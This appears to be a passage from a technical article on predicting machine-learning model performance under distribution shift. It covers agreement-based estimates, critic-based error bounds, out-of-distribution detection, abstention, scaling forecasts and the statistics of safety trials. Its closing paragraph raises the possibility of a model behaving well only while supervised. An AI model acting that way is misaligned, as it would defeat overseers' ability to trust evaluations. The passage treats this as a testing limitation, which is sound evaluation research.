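| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Both networks are 80% accurate in every row. In the last row they always agree, so estimating their accuracy from their agreement rate would give 100%.

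*Agreement-on-the-Line* reduces this problem by measuring how agreement between networks changes from one distribution to the other. It compares the predictions of many pairs of networks and fits a line to their agreement on the probit scale, which researchers also use for accuracy on the line. Suppose pairs that agree on 84.1% of familiar images agree on 69.1% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 97.7% of familiar images agree on 93.3% of new ones, so that the probit falls by 0.5 in both cases. If accuracy follows the same line, a network with 90% accuracy on familiar images should have about 78% on new ones.

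On the eight datasets where agreement followed a line, the average error of these estimates was at most 2.1 percentage points on seven and 3.9 on the other. On two datasets without a clear line, it was about 5 points. Engineers can check for the line without labels, which gives them some warning of larger errors. But if the networks all rely on the same shortcut, they may keep agreeing after it stops working, and the estimate will be too high.

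Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

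Pairing models from different developers does little to prevent both from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal signals as well as from their answers. With one way of reading internal signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

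Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is more than 72, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, there is no contradiction to expose the error. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that two models accepted by how likely they were to be false. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only 64% to 66% on new ones, so distribution shift made the detector less accurate too.

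### A bound from a hostile critic

For some decisions, an upper limit on error is more useful than a best guess. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The critic is a pessimistic guess at the true labelling rule. This approach resembles Ben-David and colleagues' divergence but considers one particular network instead of every pair of functions in a class.

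Let $\hat\Delta$ be the critic's rate of disagreement with the network on new inputs minus its rate on familiar ones. With $n$ labelled familiar examples and $m$ unlabelled new ones, the network's error on the new distribution is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\hat{R}_P(f) + \hat\Delta + \sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\ln(1/\delta)}{2nm}}.$$

Suppose the network has a 5% error rate on familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of them and 22% of new ones. With 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta$ at 1%, the bound is 5% + 20% + 3.4%, or 28.4%.

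The proof assumes that the true rule does not produce a larger difference than the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg use only critics that apply a linear rule to the network's internal features or output scores. They consider the assumption reasonable because nobody chooses the true rule to make the network fail.

The red-pixel example shows what the assumption excludes. Suppose the only features are the kind of animal and the pixel's colour, and the network follows the "cat or dog" rule. A linear critic that agrees with the network on every red-pixel photograph can disagree on all the yellow-pixel cats or all the yellow-pixel dogs, but not both. If half the animals are dogs, $\hat\Delta$ is 50%, so the bound is about 50%, which is better than the vacuous bound from the divergence. But if the XOR rule were true, the network would be wrong on every yellow-pixel photograph, and the bound would be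 false.

The bound is also often loose. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, trace part of this to inputs that either distribution could produce, where the training asks the critic both to agree and to disagree. They reduce the reward for disagreeing on new inputs that look like familiar ones. This requires a further assumption, that the network's errors in the shared region are no more common in the new data. They compared the methods on a range of image datasets and one language dataset:

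| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Cases where the network did at least as well as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, critic uses internal features | 28.4 points | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, critic uses output scores | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Mishra and Liu, critic uses output scores | 11.9 points | 93% |

The table excludes networks trained to make familiar and new data look alike, because that training hides the differences a critic needs. The two bounds based on output scores held for those networks in only about three-quarters of cases.

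Training can also leave the critic too weak. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, the loss functions in earlier work can favour a critic that does not maximise the disagreement. The bound is then tighter than it should be. Their new loss found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 comparisons, but even with this loss, bounds designed for a very low failure rate failed more often than intended.

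Where labels are affordable, they are better than any of these methods. A random sample of 1,000 labelled test inputs is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the distribution shift.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 10 ways of predicting OOD performance on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They left out methods that require extra training, including the critic-based bounds. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual performance, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

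| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, faces from the hardest group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays from the hardest group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

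Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR images with artificial corruptions, but only four were effective on ImageNet photographs with similar corruptions. Earlier papers had tested on these datasets most often. A negative correlation between predicted and actual scores is worse than none, because an engineer who picked the model with the best predicted score would tend to get one of the worst.

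The methods failed most clearly when networks relied on shortcuts. In CelebA's training photographs, most people with blond hair are women, so networks confidently answer "not blond" for blond men. When Yu and colleagues tested individual classes of PACS, which involved no strong shortcut, the methods they tried mostly worked. These methods are therefore least reliable for the shifts where a warning matters most.

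Estimators that use only the model under test share its biases. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a broadly trained model as a guide. This should help if the two models make different mistakes, but the results on shared errors suggest that they may make the same ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector scores each input and flags those that look unfamiliar, instead of estimating average accuracy. One simple score is the network's highest class probability. Another, the energy score, uses $\ln\sum_k e^{s_k}$, where $s_k$ is the raw output for class $k$. For raw outputs of 6 and 0, the highest probability is 99.8% and the logarithm is about 6.0. For outputs of 1 and 0.5, the values are 62% and about 1.5, so a detector would probably flag the second input.

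*CORE* (2026) points out that such scores miss anything that doesn't affect the output. Suppose a network represents each picture by two features but bases its answer only on the first. It will be equally confident about a familiar picture with features 3 and 0 and a strange one with features 3 and 10. A score that measures distance to the training examples using both features would flag the strange picture.

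Distance scores fail if the network represents something unfamiliar as though it were familiar. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs might represent a fox much like a dog, because nothing in training required it to separate them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that both kinds of score make errors that cannot be removed, because they test for unusual features or low confidence rather than unfamiliarity.

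Other detectors described in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) model the training data directly. Some estimate how probable an input is. Others learn to reconstruct familiar inputs and flag any input they reconstruct badly.

Small shifts are the hardest to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that detectors added to a trained network did little better than chance on small covariate shifts and improved on larger ones. A small shift can still matter, as the red pixel example shows. When a detector misses an input, the network answers as usual and the user has no reason to doubt the answer.

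Theory explains part of the difficulty. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a condition that any learnable out-of-distribution detection problem must meet, and proved that detection is impossible to learn in several settings. They note that practical problems may avoid some of these settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several negative results become positive if the number of examples needed is allowed to depend on the distributions involved.

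Suppose, for example, that every unfamiliar input is at least a distance $g$ from every familiar one. With enough training examples, a detector can accept everything within $g/2$ of a training example and reject the rest. A smaller $g$ requires more examples, and no fixed number is enough for every $g$, so an engineer who doesn't know $g$ cannot tell whether the detector has had enough data.

### Abstaining and asking for help

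A system that recognises an unfamiliar situation can stop or ask a person. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes a research agenda based on this idea. One of Plaut's examples is a coffee-making robot that was trained only on empty work surfaces. If it finds a vase in the way, it cannot tell from its training data whether breaking the vase matters, so it should ask first.

Plaut and collaborators tested the idea in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of a level instead of looking for the coin. Their agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Asking for help when the agent's highest action probability was low worked moderately well. So did asking at random moments, probably because an agent that had gone past the coin stayed in the level longer and so had more chances to ask. More sophisticated detectors did no better than choosing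 at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help, possibly because a coin in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect.

Across 15 language models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, answers that a model gave a higher probability were more likely to be right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. But after fine-tuning for chat, the probabilities no longer matched how often the models were right, so answers given a 90% probability could not be assumed to be right 90% of the time.

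In another study, 12 models performed 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that the instructions may have worked by reminding the models about safety, whether or not they quit.

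Plaut and collaborators have also proved guarantees for cautious agents. Trial and error can't be safe if one action leads to permanent success, another leads to permanent failure, and the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that can ask a mentor for help can eventually do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Without a mentor, it can learn by acting only in fairly familiar situations and abstaining elsewhere. Both results assume that similar situations call for similar behaviour and that the agent can measure similarity exactly. If its measure gave little weight to a detail that changed which action was right, the agent would confidently take the wrong one.

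### Forecasting a larger model's abilities

Developers also want to predict what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training computation $C$ grows, often in the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b},$$

where developers fit $L_\infty$, $a$ and $b$ to smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted its success on a subset of programming problems fairly well, but it did worse than expected on the easiest group.

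Loss is easier to predict than success on a task. In tasks with many steps, such as long multiplication, small error rates compound. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises success on a 50-step task from about 0.5% to about 60%, so steady progress on single steps can look like a sudden new ability.

Researchers often forecast a model's accuracy in two stages, first predicting loss from training computation and then accuracy from loss. In 2024, Bhagia and colleagues used this method to forecast the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion weights from small models trained with 1% as much computation. Their forecasts were within 2 points of the true accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks but off by 6.9 points on average on four others. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results in 2025 and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend on only 39% of tasks.

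These forecasts assume that the relationship between loss and task performance stays the same as models grow. There is reason to doubt this, since among Yang and Park's 278 transformers, models with nearly the same loss had very different accuracy on unfamiliar questions. If the relationship changes unnoticed, developers may release a model with abilities they did not test for.

### Estimating rare behaviour and tracing its causes

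A failure too rare to appear in a small test can still occur often among millions of users. To predict such failures, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful response to each test prompt, even when that probability was far too small for the response to appear in ordinary sampling. It then extrapolated from the prompts with the highest probabilities.

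Suppose the probability of a particular harmful response is above one in a million for 1% of prompts, and above one in 100,000 for 0.1%. If the pattern continues, about one prompt in a million will produce that response more than 1% of the time. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. The method assumes that the pattern continues and that later prompts come from the same distribution. If users start asking about something new, the forecast could be far too low.

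Tracing an output to the training examples behind it might help predict related behaviour. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Researchers check these estimates by removing groups of examples, retraining the model and comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones. For TRAK, a widely used method from 2023, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.3 on CIFAR-10. MAGIC, a 2025 method, predicts the effects of small removals much more accurately, but it must backpropagate through the whole training run for each output.

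Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that their influence method was better than keyword search at finding examples that affected a language model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated a fact. All these methods assume that the effect of changing the training data is nearly additive. If it isn't, a behaviour could remain after developers remove the examples blamed for it.

### What 1,000 clean trials establish

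A safety test is also a sample from a distribution. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate on such trials is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

If a model completes about 1,000 trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 0.3%. That could still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To establish a limit of one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

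The calculation requires independent trials. A thousand rewordings of ten scenarios are closer to ten independent trials than to 1,000, and ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The calculation also requires a grader that detects every failure. If the grader is a language model that misses a random 30% of failures, the limit rises to about 0.43%. If the grader shares a blind spot with the model under test, the trials set no limit on the rate of that kind of failure.

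The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the trials. If no situation is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the tests, and the model behaves the same way in both, the limit rises to 3%. But if 1% of real uses involve a situation that the tests never included, and the model always fails there, its overall failure rate is at least 1%. Running more trials from the same tests would not reveal these failures.

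Supervision may be one such difference. Plaut points out that moving from supervised to unsupervised work is itself a distribution shift, and that a model could behave well only while it is supervised. If every trial is supervised, the rules "behave well" and "behave well when supervised" give the same results, just as the two rules for cats and dogs do when every pixel is red. Developers can make tests more realistic and check samples of real use after release, but some failures, such as a successful cyberattack, cause damage before anyone labels them.
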